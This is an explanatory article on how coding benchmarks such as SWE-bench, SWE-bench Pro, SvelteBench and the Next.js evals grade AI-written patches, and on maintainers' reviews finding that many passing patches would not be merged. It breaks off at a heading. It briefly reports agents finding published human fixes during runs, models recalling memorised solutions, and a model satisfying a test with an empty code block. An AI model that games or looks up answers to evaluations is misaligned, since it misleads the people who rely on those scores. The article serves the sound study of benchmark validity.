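# Building a coding benchmark with open-source maintainers: turning reviewer judgement into programmatic tests

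## How coding benchmarks have graded patches since 2023

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with a procedure for grading the answers. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare language models and track their progress. Since 2023, the best-known benchmarks have taken their tasks from open-source software, where the code, bug reports and fixes are public, and have graded the answers with automatic tests. These tests are cheap to run and give a clear result, but they check only what their writers thought to check. The benchmarks also copied little of the process by which a change normally enters a project. For these reasons, from 2025 on, some benchmark designers asked open-source maintainers what they would accept. FrontierCode, a benchmark that appeared in June 2026, grew out of that approach.

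### One change, from proposal to merge

In an invented example, a Python library converts durations to seconds, so `parse_duration("1h30m")` returns 5400. A user finds that adding a space, as in `"1h 30m"`, produces an error, and files a report, called an issue, on GitHub, the website that hosts the project. A volunteer takes up the issue, downloads the project in its current state (the base commit) and changes a few lines. The volunteer then submits these line changes, called the patch, in a pull request, which is a proposal that the project adopt them.

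In many projects, software checks a patch before a person does. A service called continuous integration runs the project's tests whenever someone proposes a change. A test is a small program that calls the project's code with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. This comparison is called an assertion, and it must hold for the test to pass. The same service often runs a linter, which reads code without executing it and flags unused variables, misordered imports and other departures from the project's style rules.

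Then a maintainer, someone with authority to accept or refuse changes, reads the patch. Maintainers care about more than whether the code works. This one notices that the volunteer has written a new function for stripping spaces although the library already has one, and asks the volunteer to call the existing function. The maintainer also asks for a test that would catch the bug if it came back. The volunteer revises the patch, the tests and the linter pass, and the maintainer merges the pull request into the main code.

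### How SWE-bench makes a task from a pull request

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned public GitHub pull requests into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that a maintainer had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files, which suggested that the contributor had written a test for the fix. For each candidate, they reset the project to its base commit, added only the pull request's tests, and ran them. They then applied the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again. They kept the candidates that installed and ran without errors and had at least one test go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

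For each task, the model receives the text of the issue as its prompt, averaging 195 words, and the whole project at the base commit, typically about 3,000 files. It has to return a patch. The reference solution, which SWE-bench calls the "gold patch", is the patch that the maintainer merged. The model does not receive the gold patch or the tests.

Suppose the merged pull request in the duration library left these two tests behind, with one assertion each:

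```python
def test_space_between_units():
    assert parse_duration("1h 30m") == 5400

def test_no_space():
    assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400
```

`test_space_between_units` fails at the base commit because the function raises an error, and it passes once the merged patch is applied. This makes it a fail-to-pass test, which checks that a patch fixes the reported problem. `test_no_space` passes both before and after the change, so it is a pass-to-pass test, which catches patches that fix the new case but break an old one. To grade a model's patch, SWE-bench applies it to the base commit and runs both tests. The task counts as resolved only if both pass, with no partial credit. The final score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

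Real tasks have more tests than this, but often only one of them checks that the issue is fixed. In SWE-bench, 60% of tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, while a median of 51 further tests check that older behaviour still works.

With this design, nobody has to read the answers, and a model can solve the problem in its own way, because the tests run the code rather than compare its text with the reference solution. The tasks were also very hard at first. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of them, though that result is now outdated.

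### False positives and false negatives

A grader of this kind can accept a bad patch (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative).

False positives come from cases that nobody tested. A patch to the duration library might delete only the first space. Both tests above would pass, but `"1h 30m 10s"` would still produce an error. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a real example in seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. The issue asked that `PolyFit`, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, handle missing data. The test in the pull request covered only data in which both x and y had missing values. IBM's coding agent SWE-1.0 submitted a patch that dropped the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. SWE-bench counted the task as resolved, even though the patched function stops with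 an error when a value is missing from x alone.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a false negative from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a method accepted an argument called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer who read only that report might well make the argument work, but the project had decided to retire it. The test from the merged pull request therefore requires a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed, with the text "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence about its removal in version 0.24. None of this is in the issue. The contributors settled on the wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read. A patch that makes the argument work fails, and so does a patch that retires it with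 a differently worded warning.

In both cases, the test was adequate for its original purpose, which was to check whether one particular patch worked. SWE-bench uses the same test to judge patches that the test's author never saw. Tests that miss cases inflate the score of every agent that submits a half-finished fix, while tests that require unstated details limit the score an honest solver can reach. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

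### Screening out unfair tasks

OpenAI tried to raise that ceiling in August 2024 with SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that it released together with SWE-bench's creators. It had 93 software developers experienced in Python review 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers independently rated each task on whether the issue was too unclear to act on and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. Ratings ran from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for more severe problems, and OpenAI discarded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or higher on either question.

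The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. These and other faults eliminated 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI conceded that the rule was probably too strict, since one concerned reader out of three could eliminate a task. One of the remaining tasks comes from the algebra library sympy, where a function crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue includes the expression, and the test checks that the function now handles it.

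In 2024, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, using the best open-source harness of the time (a harness is the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code). Scores also rose within each band of estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

This kind of screening could do less about false positives. The structured questions covered vague issues and unfair tests, so developers could report a test that was too easy to pass only in a free-text field. They also didn't necessarily know the projects, although OpenAI gave them time to read the code. A careful outsider can see that a test requires a sentence missing from the issue, but will find it much harder to notice an input that the test's author forgot.

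### Adding the missing tests

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, pointed out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch can therefore break a part of the project whose tests are in another file and still pass. They ran every test file in each project on three agents' passing patches from SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

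UTBoost goes further by having a language model write new tests. Given the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project, the model picks the files, then the functions, then the lines where the new tests belong. UTBoost then runs these tests on the reference solution and on AI patches that had passed the old ones. Where the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 26 Verified tasks, all of which had passed the developers' screening, and in 23 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks. Some tasks belong to both, so the total is 36. Of the patches that had passed the old tests, 92 of 584 were wrong on the 26 Verified tasks and 170 of 599 on the 23 Lite tasks.

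UTBoost's total is higher, at 345 mislabelled patches (176 in Lite and 169 in Verified), because it also includes patches mislabelled through a parsing fault. SWE-bench determines which tests passed by searching the text log of the test run, and its parser misread entries that ran over two lines. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Repairing the parser exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. The total of 345 is therefore only partly a measure of weak tests. It is probably also an undercount, since UTBoost can examine a task only if some agent has already passed it.

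All of these methods treat the reference solution as the standard, but a patch can differ from it without being wrong. Wang and colleagues built a tool, PatchDiff, that searches for tests on which a model's patch and the reference solution behave differently. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Some of these patches were clearly wrong. In sympy, for example, creating a point with evaluation switched off raised a false error about imaginary coordinates. One agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates. However, when the researchers inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand, they judged only 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. They could not be sure about the rest, often because the issue did not specify the correct behavior. Taking the two weaknesses together, Wang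 and colleagues estimated that scores on Verified were about six points too high.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later and more aggressive effort, used a language model to write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and then to write tests to catch them. It also generated correct variants of the reference solution and loosened any new test that rejected one. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified that had passed the original tests. That is 19.78%, much higher than the earlier figure. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

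It is less certain how many of those rejections a maintainer would endorse. The leading example in *SWE-ABS* concerns a Django function that gives a database password to another program. That program's settings must be text, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test used the password `'secret'`, which is already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. A new test rejects them by using a number as the password. A numeric password would cause a crash, so a reviewer could reasonably object to such a patch. However, the request, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, was to change how Django launches the program and did not mention numeric passwords. Language models also decide, by majority vote among three, which variants count as equivalent to the reference solution. The 19.78% is therefore best read as the share of passing patches that fail a stricter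 and partly machine-made standard. Even if a substantial share of the rejections were wrong, there would still be more false positives than UTBoost found.

### Rewriting the prompt

If a test requires something that the issue does not mention, benchmark developers can change the test, drop the task, or tell the model what the test requires. Scale AI, a company that produces training and evaluation data, took the third approach in SWE-bench Pro, introduced in September 2025 (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Scale Labs says that human experts refine under-specified issues "instead of discarding" them.

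The benchmark is larger and harder than its predecessors. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. It excludes trivial edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Its designers tried to keep the tasks out of models' training data by choosing public projects under licences that restrict commercial reuse and buying private code from start-ups.

Each prompt has up to three parts: a problem statement in the style of an issue, a list of requirements that a person writes while consulting the tests, and, if the tests call a new function or class by name, an interface section that gives the name. One task asks the model to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online catalogue. The requirements specify that a certain list must contain the entry `google_books` and that a function named `stage_from_google_books` must fetch the data.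 If a test checks for a particular error string, the requirements state that the code must produce exactly that string. The scikit-learn task would have been fair under this rule. Reviewers also read the fail-to-pass tests and removed those that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

Deng and colleagues measured how much the additions helped. GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full prompt, under a limit of 50 steps and two dollars per task, and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. They attribute the difference to false negatives, which surely explain much of it. Some of it may have another cause, because a list of requirements also specifies what to build and where, which would help a model even if the tests accepted every correct solution.

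The method also removes many of the choices that a reviewer would normally judge. In an ordinary project, a contributor chooses names, decides where new code belongs and works out which cases matter. A SWE-bench Pro prompt specifies much of this in advance so that the tests can run. According to the paper's limitations section, a real task may have correct solutions that fail the original tests, and verifiers that could recognise any valid solution would be better.

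### OpenAI gives up Verified, then Pro

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

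The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was narrow tests, OpenAI's term for tests that enforce details of the implementation. One task, from the Python linter pylint, is to make a diagram tool take account of type annotations. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the merged pull request happened to introduce and that does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any assertion runs. Another 18.8% of the tasks had wide tests, which check behaviour that the prompt leaves out. One such task comes from a sympy pull request that fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three even though the prompt describes only one.

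The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, not to Verified as a whole. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Because the best models already scored around 80%, these tasks are enough to make most of the remaining gap to 100% uninterpretable.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task to try to draw out details that they could not have inferred. All three could reproduce parts of the reference solution or the issue text for some tasks. Given a fragment of one Django issue, GPT-5.2 supplied the file, the method and the exact condition that the human fix had added. Contamination also makes tests that require unstated details more misleading, because a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage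 over one that only programs well. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the prompt did not mention.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro in the meantime. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a subsequent audit, in which software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, and experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra,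 2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026.

Tests still enforced details that the prompt did not specify, despite the handwritten requirements, and some prompts still omitted things that the tests checked or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers also named low coverage, where an incomplete fix can pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks; the software agents did so in only 4.1%. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken and 531 are sound, a model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, of which at least 56 must be broken. It may pass those because the tests are lax, or because it guesses or remembers what it was not told. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, documents that an agent can also find the published fix while it works. Outsiders cannot easily tell which passes were on broken tasks because OpenAI published its finding without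 labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra complains.

OpenAI attributes the trouble to using issues and pull requests that people wrote to work with one another, often over a long exchange. As a result, the description, code and tests do not always fit together as a self-contained problem. OpenAI calls for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for evaluation.

### Code that passes and does not fit

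Every repair so far has addressed whether the tests check for the right behaviour, and for enough of it. Maintainers also judge how a patch is written, but SWE-bench took the tests from each pull request and left out the review. Its score therefore doesn't depend on whether a patch follows the project's conventions, uses its existing functions, or is easy for the next contributor to read.

SWE-bench warned in 2023 that tests alone are not sufficient, because generated code can pass them and still be less complete, less efficient or less readable than a person's. Jimenez and colleagues read 11 patches, some from Claude 2 and some from their own model, and found primitive code that made little use of existing libraries or the surrounding project and ignored local habits such as how a project writes its imports. The human patches often improved the structure of the code as well as fixing the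 issue. Eleven patches from 2023 are no guide to how models write now, but the warning about grading is still relevant. Two years later, Deng and colleagues still listed rubrics and human judgement of maintainability as future work.

The omission mattered in practice, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that maintainers reject many of the patches that pass. For example, the duration library's maintainer sent back a patch that passes both tests but adds a second function for stripping spaces when the library already has one.

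## Library communities write checks for their own conventions, 2025

Some objections in code review concern a single project, like the duplicate function in the duration library. Others apply to everyone who uses a certain library or framework (a framework supplies a program's overall structure, and developers write the parts that go inside it). When a framework's maintainers replace an interface, they usually deprecate the old one but keep it working for a while so that existing programs don't break. Language models had been trained on years of code written before such changes, so in 2025 they often wrote programs that worked but used outdated interfaces.

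Svelte, a framework for building web pages, was a bad case. A Svelte program consists of components, small files that each describe one part of a page, such as a button with a counter. Version 5, released in October 2024, changed much of the syntax and introduced runes, keywords that begin with a dollar sign. The abridged Svelte documentation that SvelteBench, a benchmark for Svelte code, supplied to models in some of its runs includes these replacements:

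| Purpose | Svelte 4 | Svelte 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A value the page keeps up to date | `let count = 0` | `let count = $state(0)` |
| A value computed from another | `$: double = count * 2` | `const double = $derived(count * 2)` |
| Response to a click | `on:click={...}` | `onclick={...}` |

*This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY* (Khromov, 2025) attributes the models' trouble to training data in which the new syntax was rare. Khromov, who created SvelteBench, also observed that assistants mixed the old syntax with the new or invented syntax that had never existed. In the GitNation conference talk *How I Taught LLMs How to Svelte*, Svelte maintainer Paolo Ricciuti calls it unfortunate that the Svelte 5 rewrite came out just before models became good at code.

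### Nesbitt's proposal

In November 2025, Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who builds tools for tracking open-source packages, proposed that each community write its own benchmark. He had noticed that outside Python and JavaScript, AI tools made fewer syntax errors than mistakes of convention, such as using old package versions, deprecated interfaces and outdated idioms. He blamed the benchmarks' focus on Python. HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems, MBPP has about a thousand more, DS-1000 covers data science in Python, and SWE-bench also draws on Python projects. The research engineers who build these benchmarks work in Python. A company that never tests its model on Elixir cannot see that the model writes poor Elixir, and has little incentive to improve it. Maintainers see these mistakes when they review AI-written pull requests, which they do regularly, but they had no way to pass on what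 they knew.

Under the proposal, maintainers would submit tests to a public repository, based on the faults they kept finding in review. GitHub's automation service would run the tests on current models every month and publish the results. Nesbitt wanted to start with Ruby, Elixir, Go and Rust, and to keep separate tests for each major version of a framework, so that the results could show if a model was good at Rails 7 but bad at Rails 8. He expected published scores to put pressure on AI companies. Even if the companies ignored the scores, writing the tests would require a community to spell out what it considers good code.

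In the proposal's sample task for Hanami, a Ruby framework, the model has to create a route, the rule that connects a web address to the code that answers it. The grader runs a test and also checks that the file `config/routes.rb` contains the text `get '/users/:id'`. This second check is meant to enforce a framework convention that is sound and easy to state. But it would wrongly reject the same line written with double quotation marks, which mean the same thing to Ruby here.

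Nesbitt left open who decides what is correct when a community has several accepted idioms, but suggested it would probably be whoever writes the benchmark. His diagnosis is also incomplete. JavaScript was one of the two languages he considered well served, yet models wrote outdated code for Svelte, a JavaScript framework. A popular language can have a recently changed framework, and a general benchmark for the language won't reveal that models write outdated code for it.

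### SvelteBench

Khromov had SvelteBench running by May 2025, half a year before Nesbitt's proposal. Svelte Society's *This Week in Svelte, Ep. 111* introduces Khromov as a Svelte ambassador, a role that involves promoting the framework and helping its users but doesn't carry a maintainer's authority over its code. The Svelte project later took up the benchmark itself, and by December 2025 it had a new version, *ai-sdk-bench*, in its own repository.

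In the original design, described in Svelte Themes' *Svelte Bench*, a contributor adds a task by creating a folder with a prompt and a file of tests. The model writes a component, and the software runs the tests on it. Svelte's version adds a reference solution to each task and a command that checks that every solution passes its own tests.

SvelteBench takes its scoring from HumanEval. Because a model can give a different answer each time, the software asks for several answers to each task. If the model writes *n* components and *c* of them pass every test, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

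pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a single attempt this reduces to pass@1 = c/n. If a model writes ten counters and seven pass, its pass@1 on that task is 0.7. The overall score is the average across tasks, and it estimates how often a developer who asks once gets a working component.

Svelte (2026) published the full record of a run from 20 January 2026, which shows what the tests check. GLM-4.7-FlashX, a cheap Chinese model, completed seven of the nine tasks. One prompt asks for a counter that starts at 0 and uses the `$state` rune. The tests display the component in a simulated browser, check that it reads "0", click the plus button, and check that it now reads "1". They find each button by a label in the markup, such as `increment-button`. The prompt includes the complete tests, which gives the model the labels. This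 removes the hidden-name problem that made some SWE-bench tasks unfair, but it also lets a model write code to pass the tests rather than to fulfil the request. Another prompt asks for a greeting in blue, centred text. Its tests check only the words and the name of a style class, so red text would pass if the class had the expected name.

### Two ways to check for the current interface

Suppose that Svelte's maintainers want to enforce "use `onclick`, not `on:click`". They could search the source text or test the rendered page:

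```ts
// On the source text
expect(source).not.toContain("on:click");

// On the rendered page
await user.click(screen.getByTestId("increment-button"));
expect(screen.getByTestId("count-value")).toHaveTextContent("1");
```

The second assertion accepts both versions because the deprecated syntax still works. In the January run, GLM first wrote `on:click` for the counter, then submitted its draft to an optional checking tool, which warned that the syntax was deprecated and named the replacement. GLM switched to `onclick` and passed. In the next task, it skipped the tool, left `on:click` in place and also passed. The tool was available to the model throughout the run, but its checks were not part of the grade.

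Searching the source text for `on:click` would have caught the second component, but it would reject a correct component with a comment such as "replaces the old on:click" and accept one that uses `on:input`, which is deprecated in the same way. Such a search would also reject some code that has to use the old form. A component from a library that hasn't moved to Svelte 5 may still dispatch click events the old way, so a developer who uses it has to listen with `on:click`. The Svelte compiler therefore warns about the syntax on ordinary page elements but not on components. Someone who didn't know the framework well would probably overlook this exception.

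The benchmark tests the `$inspect` rune, a debugging aid, by checking the browser's log for the words "init" and "update", which the rune writes when it runs. A component could write both words to the log itself without using `$inspect`, so the test doesn't prove the claim in its comment that three forms of `$inspect` are working.

One prompt in the run asks the model to double a number using `$effect`, a rune that runs code whenever a value changes. GLM wrote an `$effect` containing only comments, calculated `number * 2` directly in the markup, and passed. A check that searched the source for the word `$effect` would also have accepted this. Svelte's abridged documentation for models says to save `$effect` for side effects such as logging and not to use it to keep one value in step with another, which is what the prompt asks for. GLM's code would have been better without the empty block,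 but it would then have ignored the instruction to use `$effect`.

A later copy of *ai-sdk-bench* lists an additional file for each task that uses static analysis (examining code without running it) to check whether a component follows Svelte's best practices. The January run already had a code validation step, but it accepted the deprecated syntax and the empty `$effect`. It also accepted a component that couldn't compile because of a syntax error, which suggests that the step only looked for particular pieces of text. *Svelte Evals*, an independent project by Svelte Themes, checks separately whether the code compiles, whether it uses the Svelte 5 forms, and whether it works.

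### Vercel's evaluations of Next.js

Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, came closer to Nesbitt's idea of a benchmark by the people responsible for the code. Baker, who works for Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI-assisted development, noted in *If agents use your tool, you need evals* that this was rare. Most comparable benchmarks came from third parties, including independent developers. Nuxt (2025), another web framework, opened a repository of evaluations that November.

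Vercel's *Next.js Evals* contains more than fifty tasks, each of which gives the model a small but complete application to change. The software then builds the application, runs a linter and runs the tests, and the task counts as passed only if all three succeed. The failing tests were originally visible in the applications. According to SourcePulse's *next-evals-oss*, a later version hides the assertions from the agent.

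Vercel also had to repair its tests. Vercel engineer Jude Gao reports in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* that the early tests enforced implementation details, a fault OpenAI often found in SWE-bench Verified. Gao's team rewrote them to check behaviour and added tasks on interfaces new in Next.js 16.

Some conventions still call for a check on how the agent got its result. One task asks the agent to turn on partial prerendering, which sends the fixed parts of a page at once and fills in the rest afterwards. Next.js used to control this with a setting called `experimental.ppr` and now uses `cacheComponents: true`. According to Next.js' *Add PPR evals and fix env loading for agent-eval 0.9.5*, a description of a code change from spring 2026, the task checks that the agent knows the new setting. An assertion to that effect (an illustration, not Vercel's code) could search the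 settings file:

```ts
const text = readFileSync("next.config.ts", "utf8");
expect(text).toMatch(/cacheComponents:\s*true/);
```

The first line reads the file as text, and the second requires the name of the setting, a colon, optional spaces and `true`. The test would accept a commented-out line and reject a valid one with quotation marks around the name. A better test would load the settings as the framework does and check that `cacheComponents` is true, however the agent wrote it. That isn't possible for `onclick`, which is a way of writing code and has no value to look up.

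As in the scikit-learn task, the agent has to supply a detail without being told to. Here, though, the detail is in the public documentation, where a developer who didn't know it would be expected to look it up.

Gao tested how much looking up the documentation helps a coding agent. Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tasks. Its code built in 84% of them and satisfied the linter in 95%, but passed the tests in only 63%, which means that much of the failing code still built and passed the linter. Gao then added a short index of the documentation to `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions that coding agents read when they start work, and the agent passed every task. The improvement is large, but the sample seems small. The percentages fit a set of 19 tasks, which would mean the agent went from passing 10 to passing 19. In March 2026, Next.js (2026) began to include such a file in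 new projects by default.

### What the perfect scores mean

Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 100% on SvelteBench by the end of 2025, according to the developer's post *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench* (2025), so the benchmark could no longer show whether a later model was better.

Next.js followed the same pattern a little later. In its results published by November 2026, five of 16 current agents passed every task without the extra documentation, and 11 did with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured in April, passed 36% of tasks without the documentation and 64% with it. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer agents' advantage, because tasks added after an old model's last run count as failures for that model. The scoring is also generous, because a task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. An agent that gets a task right half the time therefore has about a 94% chance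 of credit for it (1 − 0.5⁴).

Even so, it seems clear that models can learn a convention once somebody has stated it and written a test for it. Gao's agent needed only the documentation, not new training, and later models succeeded without the extra help. The perfect score on SvelteBench is weaker evidence, since tests like those in the January run accepted deprecated code. The benchmark's tasks and tests are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

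A perfect score is weak evidence of how a model would do in review on a large project. GLM's counter is under twenty lines long and depends on no other code, so there is no existing function to duplicate, no neighbouring style to match and no older feature to break. The Next.js applications are more realistic, but they are small and Vercel built them for the purpose. In a mature project, a maintainer may also object that a change is too large or in the wrong place. The duration library's volunteer could not have learned from a documentation index that the maintainer wanted the existing function for stripping spaces.

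## Maintainers review patches that passed the tests, 2025 to March 2026

METR has run two studies of how often a patch that passes a mature project's tests is also good enough to merge. In the first, from August 2025, METR staff reviewed the patches. In the second, a larger study published in March 2026, the projects' maintainers reviewed them.

### Fifteen patches from one model

The August study grew out of METR's randomised trial in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. Yet the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. One possible explanation was that agents' code could pass the tests and still need a lot of work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small check of this idea on 18 issues from the trial.

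Fifteen of the issues came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic harness, received each issue and the project at its base commit, but not the tests from the human pull request. In several runs it found the human pull request on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs.

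The agent passed all of the human-written tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR then chose one run per issue at random, and its staff had time to read 15 of the resulting patches, four of which had passed the tests. The staff counted a patch as mergeable only if it had none of five kinds of fault, and none of the 15 patches qualified.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed the tests |
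|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 (two tasks needed none) | 3 of 4 |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Every patch had at least three of these faults. Apart from the first row, the passing patches did about as badly as the failing ones, so the test result was a poor guide to whether the agent had done the rest of the work. The agent had instructions to run any linting steps the project had, yet 11 of the 15 patches had linting, formatting or type errors.

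One passing patch has almost the same flaw as the volunteer's patch to the duration library. The issue asks for a function that slices a string by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several codes counts as one. stdlib-js already has a function that counts such characters, and the human patch calls it. The agent wrote its own:

```js
// Human patch
numClusters = numGraphemeClusters( str );

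// Agent's patch, calling a new function that it added below
breaks = findAllBreaks( str );
count = breaks.length + 1;
```

METR judged the two versions functionally identical, but the agent's was longer, included redundant type checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the agent's patch mergeable.

For the four passing patches, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers needed for a whole task. Across all 15 patches, the average was 42 minutes. METR describes these estimates as very rough and subjective, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

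Four passing patches are too few to show how often a passing patch is mergeable. Even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. METR's staff also lacked a maintainer's knowledge of the projects. In another stdlib-js task, the agent's function returned the array it had received, while the human's returned nothing. The issue did not specify what the function should return, and METR's reviewer could not tell which version was right.

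### A blind review by maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026): two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing framework pytest. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set.

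The patches came from runs that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had made with five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project's historical version. The maintainers reviewed the patches as they would any pull request, with two exceptions. Continuous integration could not run on the old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. That request made the review more lenient than the one in August, when all four passing patches had lost marks for their tests.

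The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes. If they requested changes, they gave a main reason: the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs (core functionality), it broke other code, or its code quality was too low. They also rated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It mixed the AI patches with 47 human ones chosen at random from the "golden patches", METR's term for the patches that the projects had merged for these tasks. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not that their projects had already merged them.

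METR puts the number of AI patches at 296. Press accounts such as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* repeat this total without separating passing patches from failing ones, so a reader could take all 296 as passing. METR's appendix lists 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 passing patches for the individual models, a total of 265. The remaining 31 match the number of failing patches that maintainers read in a pilot and a later check, which METR left out of its main results. METR's check for ordering effects uses 329 reviews of passing patches, 17 more than the 312 patches (265 AI and 47 human), and METR does not explain the difference.

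### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or about 32 of the 47, although their projects had merged every one. METR treats 68% as the score these maintainers would give a set of fully acceptable patches, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

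Before the adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. In both cases METR counted a patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would refuse. The two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If *t* is the average test score and *m* the average acceptance rate, then

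t − m = 34.9

t − m/0.68 = 24.2

which gives *m* ≈ 23% and *t* ≈ 58%. Out of 100 tasks, then, the average model passed the tests on 58, and the maintainers would have merged 23 of those patches. They refused about 60% of the passing patches. The adjustment raises 23 to 33 and so lowers the refused share to a little over 40%, which METR describes as roughly half. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the unadjusted rates.

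Dividing by 68% assumes that reviewers reject a third of good patches but never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw score of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. METR's error margins also leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The data clearly show a gap, but they don't support a figure as precise as 24.2 points.

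Reviewers' fussiness over final details does not explain the gap either. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted every AI patch that reached that level as a success, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points. By the same calculation as before, only about six in ten of the passing AI patches reached it.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These figures are less reliable than the acceptance rates because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate.

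### Why the maintainers said no

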